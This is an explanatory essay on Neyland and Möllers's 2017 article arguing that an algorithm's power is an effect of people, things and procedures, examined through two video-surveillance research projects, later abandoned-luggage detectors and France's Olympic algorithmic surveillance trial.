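# Neyland and Möllers (2017) on algorithmic IF…THEN rules and power

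## The argument that power is an effect and not a property of algorithms

*Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power* is an article by the sociologists Daniel Neyland and Norma Möllers, which the journal *Information, Communication & Society* published online in 2016 and in print in the first issue of 2017. An algorithm here is a set of rules that a computer follows, and many such rules have the form "IF this condition holds, THEN do that". Social scientists had been writing for some years about the power of algorithms to sort people and to decide what they see. Neyland and Möllers argue instead that an algorithm's apparent power is "an effect and not a cause of events", something that people, machines, documents and procedures have to produce together, and often fail to.

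Neyland and Möllers draw on ethnography, the long, close observation of people at work. Each followed a three-year project that was trying to build automatic video surveillance for transport hubs. This software, known as video analytics, searches camera footage for set types of object or event and alerts an operator. An alert depends on an assemblage of people, things and resources, held together by practice and process. In the accepted manuscript, Neyland and Möllers call this assemblage "algorithmic association" and argue that any power derives from it.

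The article belongs to a special issue on "the social power of algorithms", edited by the sociologist David Beer, whose introductory essay (2017) has the same title. Among the other contributors, Taina Bucher asked how algorithms make people feel, and Karen Yeung examined the "hypernudge", the use of big data to steer people's choices. In their abstract, Neyland and Möllers put the title's phrase "social power" in inverted commas and said they would scrutinise it.

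### The two projects

Neyland, of Goldsmiths, University of London, joined an EU-funded project co-ordinated by a management consultancy. The other partners included a large technology firm, two teams of academic computer scientists and a team of social scientists with ethnographic access. An airport and a national rail operator provided sites for developing and testing the system. It had to detect abandoned luggage, people moving the wrong way through a security point or station exit, and people entering places such as railway tracks or closed offices.

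The article doesn't name this project, but the grant number in its acknowledgements also appears on a leaflet, ADDPRIV's *Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance*, and Neyland co-wrote an official ADDPRIV report, McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland's *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations* (2014). CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, from the EU's database of research results, places the trials at Milan's Linate airport and at Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid. It also gives privacy as a purpose, which the article's outline of the project omits. By its estimate, less than 1% of stored surveillance video is useful against crime. The system would keep the footage connected with a suspicious event, including earlier and later images of the same person from other cameras, and securely erase the rest. A decision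 that some video was "relevant" would therefore both draw an operator's attention to a traveller and determine whose images stayed on file.

Möllers studied a German government-funded project, and the Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for part of her own research. The group consisted of four academic teams (computer scientists, geoscientists and legal scholars), two private research institutes, a consulting agency for the cost-benefit analysis and an IT company that was supposed to integrate the system. Officers from regional police crime units were there to share their expertise in spotting criminal behaviour. The software's task was vaguer than in Neyland's study. It was meant to recognise "dangerous" situations in real time, so that operators could stop watching screens and step in before anything happened. Automation would also save on staff. Möllers's field notes from 2011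 record conversations with programmers, work on the cameras and a demonstration for the funders.

### The writers under criticism

Neyland and Möllers direct their argument at scholars who write about algorithms as things that act. They quote the sociologist Scott Lash, who wrote in 2007 that "power is increasingly in the algorithm", and Beer, who in a 2009 article credited algorithms with "the capacity to shape social and cultural formations". They also quote Kevin Slavin's remark in a 2011 TED talk that algorithms "acquire the status of truth". Companies keep their software secret, and even open software is hard to follow. The literature therefore tends to leave readers believing both that algorithms are powerful and that almost nobody can know them.

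The quotations do not all support the same view. Lash's phrase locates power inside the algorithm. Slavin's describes how people come to treat an algorithm's results, and any status acquired that way is already an effect that other people helped produce. Beer's case is the most doubtful. His 2009 article is titled "Power through the algorithm?", with a question mark, and Neyland and Möllers could accept that power works *through* an algorithm without changing their theory. A title is weak evidence of what an article argues, and the sentence they quote does credit algorithms with a capacity, but Beer still seems less opposed to their view than they suggest.

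Some earlier researchers had begun to treat the algorithm as less central. Scott Kushner found in 2013 that automatic translation needs human "help". In a 2014 study of an online recommendation system, Blake Hallinan and Ted Striphas described oddities in customers' tastes that the algorithm could not handle and that people had to work around. Neyland and Möllers build on these studies and aim to add a general account of power.

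### Latour on having power and exerting it

Neyland and Möllers find the idea that power is an effect in the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon and John Law. Its practitioners explain social facts by tracing the links among people and things. Mladenović and Prodanović (2026), in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*, give the example of Law's study of Portuguese expansion. Law described how ships, astrolabes, experienced sailors, ocean winds and the backing of the crown together allowed Portugal to exercise control over long distances, rather than attributing the expansion to skilful politics.

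In *The power of associations* (1986), Latour started from a puzzle. A ruler who merely has power makes nothing happen, but when the ruler exerts it, other people perform the action, so the power seems to lie with them. In what Latour calls the diffusion model, a command leaves its source with a certain force and keeps going until it meets resistance. He proposes a "translation" model instead, in which a command travels only because each person in the chain takes it up and adapts it to their own projects. Nobody can store this kind of power, because it lasts only as long as the others keep acting. It is therefore a consequence of their actions and a poor explanation for them.

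Nearly twenty years later, in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour called power "the final result of a process and not a reservoir", and accused his fellow sociologists of confusing what they had to explain with the explanation. He accepted that inequality is real ("Asymmetries exist, yes") but asked where it comes from. His answer was largely that it comes from objects. Baboons have only their social skills to maintain a social order, and they have to repair it constantly. Humans delegate much of this work to objects. A barbed-wire fence, for example, keeps sheep in a field more reliably than a barking dog does, and it works when the shepherd is away.

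Latour wanted to give objects more credit, because the sociologists he opposed explained inequality by "society" and forgot about objects. Neyland and Möllers use his theory to give algorithms less credit, and they do not discuss this tension. Latour's book does allow their use of it. He warned that a hammer does not "impose" the hitting of a nail, and that there are many roles between determining an action and having no part in it, such as permitting, encouraging or blocking it. But he also said that anything that makes a detectable difference to what others do is an actor, and an alarm rule in working order plainly meets that test.

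### The argument in four steps

Neyland and Möllers do not number their premises. Set out in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. To call an algorithm powerful is to credit it with an unequal ability to create consequences for others.
2. Such an inequality exists only once the algorithm's rules take effect, that is, once the conditions in the IF part hold and the consequences in the THEN part follow.
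3. For that to happen, many people and things have to work together.
4. So the inequality is a result, and so is any power that goes with it. "The algorithm has power" describes what needs explaining and does not explain it.

In the surveillance projects, the inequality, or "asymmetry", is the division of video into relevant and irrelevant. The rule for abandoned luggage raises an alarm when a bag stays far enough from its owner for long enough. Programmers, cameras, maps of the building and security staff produce the alarm together with the code, which Neyland and Möllers call "distributed agency". They call it a short cut to conclude from the text of the rule alone that it sorts travellers into those whom security staff will check and those whom they will ignore, because this skips the work between the rule and its consequences.

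The fieldwork supports the factual claim that the work takes many people and things. The logic is weaker, because the subject changes. Power is first described as an *ability* to create consequences, but the rest of the argument is about what it takes for those consequences to occur. If power is an ability, showing that an algorithm needs a great deal of outside help to exercise it doesn't prove that the algorithm lacks it.

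### Does needing help rule out power?

The political theorists Steven Lukes and Peter Morriss think of power as a capacity that someone can have without using it. In the same way, a match is flammable even if it never leaves the box, though it needs oxygen, a dry head and somebody to strike it before it burns. Brian Barry also thought of power as a capacity. *Power and luck* (2012), an essay on Lukes's website, discusses his definition of power as a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that the person desires. Barry called power inherently counterfactual because it concerns resistance that an actor could overcome, whether or not anyone resists.

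A counterfactual test like this can easily be applied to the luggage rule. Suppose the cameras, maps and staff are in place and working, and someone changes the permitted distance between owner and bag from two metres to ten. Different travellers would then set off the alarm, so the rule itself makes a difference, even though it depends on the other parts to do so. Under Barry's full definition, however, the power would belong to the airport or to whoever picked the distance, because software has no desires. The algorithm would be a means of exercising that power. Neyland and Möllers might accept this result.

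Neyland and Möllers state two conclusions, and the match counts only against their argument for the second. The first, in their introduction, is that one cannot attribute power "solely to the algorithm as a single entity". This follows from the evidence, but it is hard to think of anyone who would deny it, since Lash presumably knew that software needs computers and people to run it. Later they call it "too simplistic" to suggest that algorithms "have" power, and they aim to move away from any assumption that the algorithm itself is in some way powerful. This second conclusion is more interesting, but it does not follow from the fact that algorithms need help to have effects. One must first accept, with Latour, that power exists only in its exercise.

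A follower of Latour can add that a property is a summary of earlier performances. In *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* (2024), Latour describes a pad of cotton that absorbs water on a laboratory bench, in front of people who do not yet know its properties. They call the cotton "hydrophilic" only afterwards, when absorbing water becomes one of its known attributes. "Flammable" arguably works the same way. People call matches flammable because countless matches have lit, and because manufacturers make them alike and everyone strikes them in air. The surveillance software had no such record. It failed important trials in both projects, so anyone who credited it with a power to detect abandoned bags or dangerous behaviour was naming the property before the performance. The oxygen a match needs is also available almost everywhere, whereas steady cameras and accurate maps exist only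 where somebody pays for and maintains them.

This is a good answer for prototypes, but it concedes a lot about software that works. Latour describes how cotton came to be called hydrophilic without denying that it is. By the same reasoning, a program that had flagged the right bags at a hundred airports for ten years would deserve the description "able to flag abandoned bags", and we could say it had this power as long as we remembered the arrangements behind the word. Read this way, Neyland and Möllers explain how algorithms come to have power and how easily they fail to get it, but it does not follow that no algorithm ever has any.

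Neyland and Möllers say at the outset that they share other scholars' concerns about discrimination and the sorting of populations, and they end by insisting that their approach "does not entail abandoning the idea that consequences follow" when organisations introduce algorithmic systems. If the division between relevant and irrelevant video holds, some people will get a visit from security and others will not. They want researchers to look for the reasons in laboratories, companies and control rooms as well as in the code. Critics of actor-network theory have long asked whether that is enough to deal with domination.

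### Beer's introduction and the idea of the algorithm

As editor, Beer accepted much of this argument. He summarises the article as a case against seeing the algorithm as a carrier of social power, and agrees that understanding how algorithms sort people requires studying the associations and dependencies that make the sorting possible. But his summary is less precise than the article when he takes "effect and not a cause" to mean that power "is realised in the outcomes of algorithmic processes". This could still mean that the algorithm produces the outcomes, whereas for Neyland and Möllers the whole arrangement produces them, and the algorithm is one part of it.

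Near the end, Beer admits that his title "suggests that algorithms have or hold some form of power," and he thanks the contributors for avoiding this problem. He says the title leads people to ask what power algorithms hold, when they could ask how power operates through them. He cites the philosopher Michel Foucault for the view that power is the thing to explain and is not itself an explanation, which is very nearly what Latour says.

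Beer also makes a separate claim, which he calls tentative, that the *idea* of the algorithm has a power of its own, apart from any code. People tend to trust a decision more when they hear that an algorithm made it, because they think of algorithms as neutral, precise and efficient, and organisations can use that trust to justify bringing in more such systems. He opens with *Casual*, a television drama in which a dating company gets into trouble because its algorithm matches couples so well that customers no longer need the site. The algorithm is fictional, but viewers still get a picture of what algorithms can do. Neyland and Möllers do not pursue this kind of power, although it could matter a good deal in projects like theirs, where funders and police officers gathered to watch software that did not yet work.

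## The IF side: what has to be in place before a rule can apply

Neyland and Möllers present the abandoned-luggage rules from Neyland's project in a half-page diagram. Four rules each detect one thing and feed a fifth, which raises the alarm.

| IF | THEN the software detects |
|---|---|
| a new object appears on screen, it belongs to the class "luggage", and it has separated from a person | left luggage |
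| a new object appears on screen and its position is inside the monitored area | left object inside area |
| the distance between person and luggage exceeds a threshold | person away from luggage |
| the person stays away for longer than a time T | luggage still unattended |
| all four of these detections are present | abandoned luggage, and ALARM |

Neyland and Möllers mention 10 metres and one minute as possible thresholds. Suppose a traveller puts down a suitcase in the departure hall, walks 12 metres to a ticket machine and stays there for 70 seconds. The suitcase is a new object of the right class, it has separated from a person, and it is inside the monitored area. Because the traveller is more than 10 metres away, the software also detects a person away from luggage. After a minute it detects that the luggage is still unattended, and the alarm reaches an operator about ten seconds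 before the traveller starts back. If she had returned after 50 seconds, the software would have made three of the four detections and no alarm would have followed.

Neyland and Möllers also mention values of 2 metres and 30 seconds. With those settings the same traveller sets off the alarm at least half a minute sooner, which makes little difference to her. The change matters more to a man who stands three metres from his bag for 40 seconds while he reads the departure board, because he sets off the alarm only under the tighter settings.

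The rules give no reason to prefer either pair of numbers. Neyland and Möllers describe the thresholds as "currently set by the system", which is odd because their article is about the people behind algorithms and the phrase doesn't identify any. Neyland (2019), in *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm*, is hardly more specific, describing them as "set as required". Somebody had to decide how far is too far, and a nervous security manager would probably choose differently from operators in an understaffed control room.

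### What the airport rules presuppose

Neyland remarks in the book that the luggage algorithm does not seem very powerful when written on a page. A camera produces only a stream of pixels, but the rules refer to objects, luggage, persons and areas. The project needed a procedure for identifying each of these from the pixels.

The software identified what was "new" by comparing live video with a map of each site. The computer scientists had made the maps by recording the fixed features of the airport and the stations from images of the empty sites. The software removed whatever matched the map, a standard technique called background subtraction. Anything left received a "pixel mask", a rough marking of its pixels, and went on to the next stage. Mapping took a lot of time and processing power, so the team did it in advance and repeated it only when a site changed. During the project, for example,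 a shop got a new front and the airport rearranged the entrance to security. The map also determined what needed no scrutiny, such as walls and counters. Passengers could never become part of the background because the scientists had mapped the building without them.

To decide whether a new object was luggage, the software compared its outline and size with models, a method called parameterisation. The computer scientists modelled the likely height, width and edges of a person, and did the same for luggage, cleaners' trolleys, signposts and other things that move about. A "200-point vector analysis" established an object's edges and suggested which model they fitted. Neyland and Möllers do not explain the technique, but presumably it described each outline by 200 points. It was fast and needed little computing power, which mattered because the system had to work in real time while running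 other tasks. The scientists presented its results as provisional, for an operator to confirm by looking at the image. The operator who receives the alarm therefore also helps to establish that the object is luggage, which blurs the line between the rule's condition and its consequence.

Separation, distance and time all require the software to follow one object from image to image. It drew a "bounding box" around each person and each piece of luggage, and attached data on the box's dimensions, the camera it appeared on, and its direction and speed. Without this tracking the distance rule would make little sense. The rule refers simply to a "person", but that has to mean the person who left the suitcase, because in a busy terminal someone is nearly always within ten metres of it.

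Neyland and Möllers point out that the conditions and consequences are nested, so what one rule detects becomes a condition of the next. An error in one rule can therefore affect the rules that depend on it. If the software mistakes a trolley for a suitcase, the distance and time rules can work correctly and still produce an alarm about the trolley.

How far this supports the article's thesis depends on whether "the algorithm" means the five rules or the whole program. The rules can do nothing alone, but the program's algorithms for background subtraction, classification and tracking do much of the work that supports them. Neyland and Möllers move between "algorithm" and "algorithmic system" without settling which they mean. Even the whole program, though, relied on people to map the building, remap it when a shop changed, choose the thresholds and look at the alerts.

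### When nobody could define "dangerous"

The German project that Möllers followed set out to sort behaviour into "dangerous" and "safe", categories that, unlike an abandoned bag, have no physical shape. Its members never managed to write an IF part for them.

Möllers's solo 2017 article, *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'*, is evidently about the same project and describes a constraint that the joint article leaves out. To protect privacy, the researchers discarded the video within seconds of analysing it and kept only the paths people had taken, so any definition of danger had to be based on movement. The police officers in the group listed 43 situations they wanted the system to detect, including drug dealing, assault, suitcase bombs and people running onto the tracks.

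Neyland and Möllers give three reasons why the researchers could not turn such situations into rules. One is that the meaning of a movement depends on its context. Two people walking towards each other may be about to exchange drugs or have a friendly chat, and their paths look the same. A doctoral student whom Möllers calls Robin also pointed out that a dangerous act may not look unusual: someone planting a bomb would walk past and discreetly leave the suitcase rather than dance around first.

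The project had brought in the police to supply the missing context, but they could not do so. At a meeting in May 2011, almost a year into the project, the coordinator asked one officer how he knew when someone was up to something. He replied that it would be great if one could deduce behaviour from movement patterns, and a researcher cried out, "Oh, so you don't know either!?" The police had learned to recognise suspicious behaviour over years of practice and could not restate this knowledge as explicit categories.

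This left the definition to the researchers, who did not want to answer for wrong decisions that might follow from it. Robin told Möllers in 2012 that they were engineers and would not take responsibility for "definitive decisions over dangerous behavior".

Robin dealt with the problem by having the software look for unusual movement. He adapted algorithms from a project that tracked seagulls by GPS, which let biologists see where the flock was and which birds had strayed from it. In a transport hub, the software would work out the usual paths from movement data, without anyone labelling examples as safe or dangerous, an approach called unsupervised learning. The new rule, which Robin said "isn't about dangerous behavior," ran roughly as follows: IF a moving object is a person, AND this person's path differs significantly from the paths of most people in the space, THEN zoom in and send an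 alarm with live video to the operators.

Neyland and Möllers treat this as a case of people rewriting a condition that they had failed to achieve, and it is probably their best example. The alarm was originally supposed to signal danger, but the same alarm now signalled unusual behaviour. It is doubtful that the new condition helped with the original problem, because the software would miss Robin's discreet bomber, who walks like everyone else, and might well flag a lost tourist. The researchers did not really avoid judging what was dangerous either, since treating rare behaviour as a sign of danger is itself such a judgement. Someone also still had to decide how large a difference was significant. The system had no users yet, and Robin left that decision to a future one.

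Möllers also reports a motive that the joint article does not mention. Robin was writing his dissertation within the project, and the seagull method suited his department's research while staying close enough to the original plan to satisfy the funder. If that is right, the requirements of a doctorate helped shape the condition for an alarm. The algorithm would then depend on research funding and academic careers as well as cameras and maps.

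The German group also lacked a fixed site. Its members worked at organisations all over the country, met every three months to integrate their components, and had no partner airport or station that would lend them a monitored space. They moved the equipment between laboratories and then to each place where they tested or presented it. A background map records one place from particular camera positions, so it was useless after a move. In the hall where they held a demonstration, other events kept changing the room's appearance and interrupting the mapping. The group never had a stable map like the one Neyland's computer scientists had to revise when a shop front changed.

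The lack of a site must have hurt the new method too, although Neyland and Möllers do not make this connection. "What most people do" depends on the place, and software can learn it only from a lot of footage of that place.

### Conditions in systems that learn

Developers now mostly train video systems on examples, and nobody has to write down how wide a suitcase is. But in the German project, where the software was meant to learn normal movement from data, people still had to choose what data it received, what an unusual path would stand for and where to put the margin. The project is therefore a partial answer to the objection that all this describes an old way of building software.

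*A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage* (Vrsalovic, Lerga and Ivasic-Kos, 2025) combines a trained detector with a hand-written rule. The detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used neural network that finds objects in an image in a single pass. It replaces the mapping and parameterisation of Neyland's project, but the rule is almost the same. A bag counts as abandoned when everyone who was near it at first has moved outside a set radius and the bag has stayed in place for a set time. Vrsalovic and colleagues suggest 10 seconds and a radius of 40 pixels, about the height of an average person in their footage.

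The radius is measured in pixels, so the area of floor it covers changes with the camera's distance and angle. This alarm, like the earlier one, therefore depends on camera placement. Vrsalovic and colleagues recommend adjusting the radius for each camera and making it smaller in crowded places, so that the system does not link a bag to strangers walking by.

Training also requires images and their labels. The researchers took footage from a camera at Düsseldorf airport and another above a pedestrian street in Rijeka, Croatia, and marked the people and luggage by hand. The combined set held 9,174 labelled objects in 474 images. One version of YOLO, already trained on a large general collection of photographs, had a mean average precision of 3.34% on test images from Düsseldorf before this extra training and 86.44% after it. This measure combines how many of the objects a network finds with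 how many of its detections are correct.

The test images came from the same airport as most of the training images, so the higher score is good evidence of how well the network works at that airport but much weaker evidence for any other. The network did about 5% better at the airport when its training included the street scenes from Rijeka, probably because both cameras looked down on people from above. Human annotators sometimes overlooked half-hidden objects, so if the network found one, the scoring could count a correct detection as an error. In 2025, the system still failed in dense crowds because it lost track of people and bags that passed behind one another.

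In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer-vision laboratories, Engdahl (2025) describes a deep-learning model as a "learned approximation of a rule". In a chapter first published in 2024, he follows an American group that adapted YOLO to recognise passing cars from a dashboard camera and estimate their carbon emissions. The group expanded a dataset from 152 classes of car to 4,900, partly because manufacturers update their models so often. It also excluded anything more than 15 metres from the camera, a limit Engdahl says it chose "relatively arbitrarily". The group then had trouble persuading people to install the equipment in their cars.

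A biologist in another of Engdahl's cases retrained YOLO to recognise the eggs, chicks and adults of a bird missing from its original training images. His team was too small to label enough pictures, so outside scientists helped at a "hackathon". Even then, the bounding boxes sometimes shifted when the birds crowded together, much as tracking fails in a packed terminal.

So the objection does little damage to the claim that algorithms depend on other things, but it does more to the method. In Neyland's project, a computer scientist could in principle look up why the software had classified a shape as luggage, because somebody had specified the outline. In a neural network, the equivalent of that outline is spread over many numerical weights, and Engdahl argues that nobody can break down their combined effect into readable rules. An ethnographer can still watch people collect images, disagree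 about labels and pick thresholds, but neither the ethnographer nor the engineers can read the resulting condition.

The hand-written part could also shrink. A network trained directly on video clips labelled "abandoned" and "not abandoned" would have no ten-metre rule to adjust. The distance that counts as too far would then depend on the people who labelled the clips, who might never have stated a number.

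## The THEN side: false alarms, failed tests and staged demonstrations

At the airport in Neyland's study, security operators watched their monitors for luggage that looked out of place and radioed colleagues on the terminal floor to inspect it. The operators estimated that they found about one such item an hour, and the computer scientists took this as the standard to match. They ran their system on live footage from the airport's cameras for six hours while the operators carried on as usual. They expected about six alerts and got 2,654.

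That is about 442 an hour, or one every eight seconds. If six of the alerts were correct, the success rate was 0.23%, and an operator would have had to dismiss about 440 false alarms for each real bag. The team assumed there were 2,648 false positives, which is just 2,654 minus the expected six. Neyland explains in his book that there were too many alerts for anyone to go through, so the team later checked a random sample. Neyland and Möllers do not give the size of the sample or say how many of its alerts were wrong. Nor do they report how many bags the system missed, although the computer scientists had wanted to know. The software may have missed some or all of the six, in which case the success rate was even lower than 0.23%. The total number of alerts may also include repeated alerts about the same stretch of wall. That total is therefore good evidence that the system would have overwhelmed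 its operators, but it doesn't show how well the software could find a bag.

In the sample, the team found that the software had mistaken shiny surfaces, bits of wall, two people hugging and someone reading the departure board for abandoned luggage. The computer scientists blamed the airport for much of this. Some cameras hung too low to see through crowds. Changing light moved the shadows, altering the apparent edges of objects and disrupting both classification and tracking. The floor also varied, so the same object stood out more in one part of the terminal than in another. The errors involving walls are harder to explain, because the background map should have removed the walls before classification. The project never solved this problem. In another of Neyland's examples, the software drew its box around a passenger's head and left out the body, which did not contrast with the background.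 Because the head was small, the software placed this "person" far away, inside a forbidden area.

The timing made things worse. The team had invited the airport's operators to come after the six hours and see figures that would prove the new system at least as effective as the old one, "but with added ethics". The operators arrived just as the results came in, and the team had to give their manager the total. The final demonstration for the project's funders was only weeks away.

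### The painting and the missing hyphen

Möllers watched the German group prepare its own demonstration in November 2011. The group was only allowed to tie its cameras to the hall's columns with string, and it put foam in between to prevent damage. The cameras vibrated, and the tracking software treated their movement as movement in the hall. It followed every pixel in the image and so could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant video. In the days before the event, builders also changed the pattern of the floor tiles, which caused serious problems for synchronising the cameras with the rest of the system.

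Police officers, security firms, industry representatives and the funders gathered around a large touch screen. A researcher called Dennis explained that someone would steal a painting from the middle of the hall and that an alarm would appear on the screen. A professor walked over to the easel and took the painting, but no alarm appeared. Dennis said he had forgotten to mention that this was also a chance "to see work in progress".

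The researchers later suggested that a small error in the format of a message, such as a missing hyphen, could stop the screen from displaying an alarm. If so, the software may have detected the theft. Neyland and Möllers do not pursue this possibility, and in their conclusion they count the episode as a failure to recognise the theft. The researchers' explanation would have suited the paper's argument better, because the IF part of the rule would have held and the THEN part would still have failed.

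Their other well-known example is weaker. In May 2011 a programmer called Marco showed Möllers some software that estimated age and gender from a face. It labelled her, a woman in her mid-twenties, as a man in his mid-forties. But Marco was developing the software for a different project, so its mistake is not evidence about the surveillance system. His response to the mistake is more interesting. He said that the computer had learned for itself which features to look for, but when it failed he went straight to the code, muttered that it "looks pretty good" and could not see what was wrong. The fault may have lain in the training images instead.

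Marco kept typing and stopped paying attention to his visitor. Neyland and Möllers call this kind of work "bricolage", a term they take from a 2014 study of finance by Donald MacKenzie and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra. It means making something work by piecing together and adjusting whatever is at hand. The German programmers looked for code in open-source libraries, combined and changed it, tested the result, hunted for the error and started again. The system had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some of which they did not fully understand because other people had written them. Many found the work dull, and some of the computer scientists did not regard coding as part of their job.

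This is a useful correction to the idea that an algorithm simply carries out its designers' plan. It is less relevant to power, because programmers patch together much successful software in the same way, and that software can still sort people very reliably once it works.

### One good spot in the airport

Neyland's team tinkered with its code too, but in the weeks before the final demonstration it mostly changed conditions at the airport. Neyland and Möllers describe the outcome as a "contained effect", an idea they draw from Fabian Muniesa and Michel Callon's work on economic experiments. A laboratory produces its results by keeping out whatever might disturb them. Getting the same result elsewhere requires recreating those conditions, which the team set out to do in one corner of a busy terminal.

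Neyland's book describes the meeting where the team decided how to proceed. A computer scientist said the system did not work well enough and proposed using recorded data. Nobody replied, even when he asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" The project had promised the funders demonstrations at both the airport and the train station, and the coordinator then laid out a plan to use a recording for the station. The team would pick footage from the best-placed cameras, at quiet times, with one type of floor and one kind of lighting. It would also record the system's responses until it had the right ones, and cut out the errors. The coordinator suggested telling the reviewers that there was not enough time to switch the system from one site to the other.

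For the airport he insisted on a live demonstration of abandoned luggage, which he called the "king" of event detection. The team chose late morning or early afternoon, when fewer passengers would walk between the camera and the bag. The computer scientists wrapped a colleague's luggage in yellow printed paper in case a colourful bag stood out better, but it made little difference. Eventually they found one small spot where the software always detected the bag. At first they had to direct the person carrying it by telephone, which the funders would have noticed. The coordinator wanted to mark the floor with a pen, then worried that the cleaners would remove the mark within a month, and someone suggested tape that the camera could not see. After two days of rehearsal, an airport employee could put the bag down in the right place and walk away naturally, and the alarm went off during the demonstration.

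Neyland was responsible for ethics in the project, and at the last preparatory meeting he said that these arrangements were hard to reconcile with accountability and transparency. The team agreed to tell the funders that the person with the bag worked for the airport and that the abandonment was staged, and to give that person instructions in front of the funders. His account of the agreement does not mention telling them about the search for a spot that worked or about the 2,654 alerts. The funders therefore knew the abandonment was staged, but they may not have known that the system might well have raised no alarm if it had been staged a few metres away.

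The computer scientists' choice of footage had already misled Neyland himself. He had shown recordings of the system at work to data protection officers, politicians, civil liberties organisations and academics, believing they were more or less typical. He learned only after the airport test that the footage came from conditions in which the software performed well.

Once the demonstration had succeeded, the team explained that the system might work less well in other terminals, which had low ceilings, poor lighting, unsuitable floors and outdated cameras. They could then blame any later failure on the building. Neyland and Möllers conclude that the algorithm could produce its effect consistently only if the rest of the world came to resemble that corner of the airport.

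Neyland and Möllers give a persuasive account of how a failed system became a successful demonstration in a few weeks, mostly through changes to its surroundings. But their account also lends some support to the view of power as a capacity. In the one good spot, the software detected the bag every time. Someone who thinks an algorithm's power can depend on conditions, as a match's power to light does, would expect this result.

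### What can failure prove?

Breakdowns show what a system depends on, such as the string that nobody thought much about until the cameras shook. But they are a poor guide to algorithms in general if the only systems studied are prototypes. A reader who believes that algorithms have power can accept all of these stories and reply that these algorithms had none because they did not work. Neyland and Möllers acknowledge this gap in a footnote, where they suggest that future research could ask what form trouble takes in systems "that are accepted as 'working'".

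France has since run a much larger trial. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed the authorities to run algorithms on live surveillance images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used software from commercial suppliers, and their own staff handled the alerts. It was still an experiment, but real operators were using commercial products, so it comes closer to meeting the request in the footnote. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), gives separate results for each type of event.

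| Operator and period | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, Olympics | abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 21 |
| RATP, Olympics | abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| SNCF, all six events | abandoned object | 206 | 423 | not given |
| SNCF, all six events | intrusion | 660 | 233 | not given |
| RATP, Olympics | intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |

SNCF received fewer abandoned-object alerts during the entire Olympics than the airport Neyland studied received in an average hour of its test. The comparison is loose because the cameras and settings differed, but the newer software was plainly far less of a nuisance, though still not much use for finding bags. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment. Among the false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from things like reflections, puddles and light. The Cannes film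 festival produced no valid abandoned-object alerts, and the Paris police did not use this function because they saw little value in it on the street.

Many of the causes would have been familiar to the computer scientists at the airport. Operators had set up the software in fine weather, but it later rained. The Gare du Nord had extra furniture for the Games. Staff had to recalibrate cameras that had been knocked out of position. The software also sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, for abandoned objects. This error affects some travellers more than others, and it could send a guard to someone who has nowhere else to sit.

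As at the airport, hardly anyone measured what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to leave objects around on purpose and check whether the software raised an alert. This would also have been staged, but it would have been a much fairer test than the demonstration Neyland's team gave its funders, as long as nobody chose the spot because the software worked there.

Weak technology explains part of this. The SNCF figures are strong evidence, because the railway used the same supplier's software for both tasks, and about a quarter of its intrusion alerts were false, compared with two thirds of its abandoned-object alerts. Checking whether a person has crossed a line is easier than working out whether a bag has been abandoned, particularly when the software cannot tell people apart and treats any passer-by as a possible owner. The cameras and locations may also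 have differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the rule and the software, so the algorithm seems to have mattered a good deal here. Neyland and Möllers could say that the rule and the software are parts of the association like any other, but they do not offer a way to tell which part matters most in a given case.

Other findings support Neyland and Möllers more than anything in their own fieldwork does. The system became more useful as the trial went on, although the software did not learn from experience. The Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement to better settings, more practised staff and smoother relations with the suppliers. The comparison is imperfect because the suppliers managed to install some updates, but it is close to a case in which the results changed without any change to the algorithm.

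The system could identify a condition correctly and still have almost no effect, which more accurate software would not have changed. During the Olympics, RATP recorded 1,569 correct alerts for intrusions, abandoned objects and dense crowds, but passed only 14 to its command post for possible action. RATP said this was because the Games had filled its stations with security teams. SNCF did not use the software at some stations because nobody could have reached the scene in time, so even a correct alert would have been useless.

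What counts as "working" is also less obvious than the footnote implies. Nearly all the RATP and SNCF staff whom the committee met wanted to keep the system permanently, while one member of the Paris police staff said that it was perhaps the future but not the present. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, reports that neither the committee nor the members of parliament who reviewed the Games thought the system had contributed significantly to the event's security. If people accept a system that has produced so few interventions, they must do so partly because of what they expect it to do later. This fits Beer's suggestion that the idea of the algorithm has an influence apart from what any code achieves.

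The French trial was originally due to end on 31 March 2025. In its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, the government then proposed extending it until 31 December 2027, according to an opposition amendment in the Assemblée nationale that sought to abolish the scheme. The Senate adopted the bill's final text on 5 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026). Parliament returned to the subject that summer with a broader security law known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical review by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures.

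## How other scholars have used and criticised the argument

Neyland returned to the argument in his 2019 book, where he puts it a little more mildly. He finds two ideas of power in the literature on algorithms. In the traditional one, an algorithm holds power and uses it to shape events. In the other, which comes from Foucault, people and things exercise power through their relations, and no single party holds it. Neyland rejects the traditional idea as an account of the luggage rules, on the same grounds as before, but he allows that the Foucauldian idea "might still hold some analytic utility". He describes the relations as a "plaiting", the word he and Möllers had used for joining people, things and documents.

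He also concedes in passing that the rules seem to set demands, and he wants researchers to ask on whom they fall. At the airport they fell on the cameras and eventually on the employee who had to put down the suitcase. An algorithm that sets such demands is still only one part of an arrangement, but it affects the other parts.

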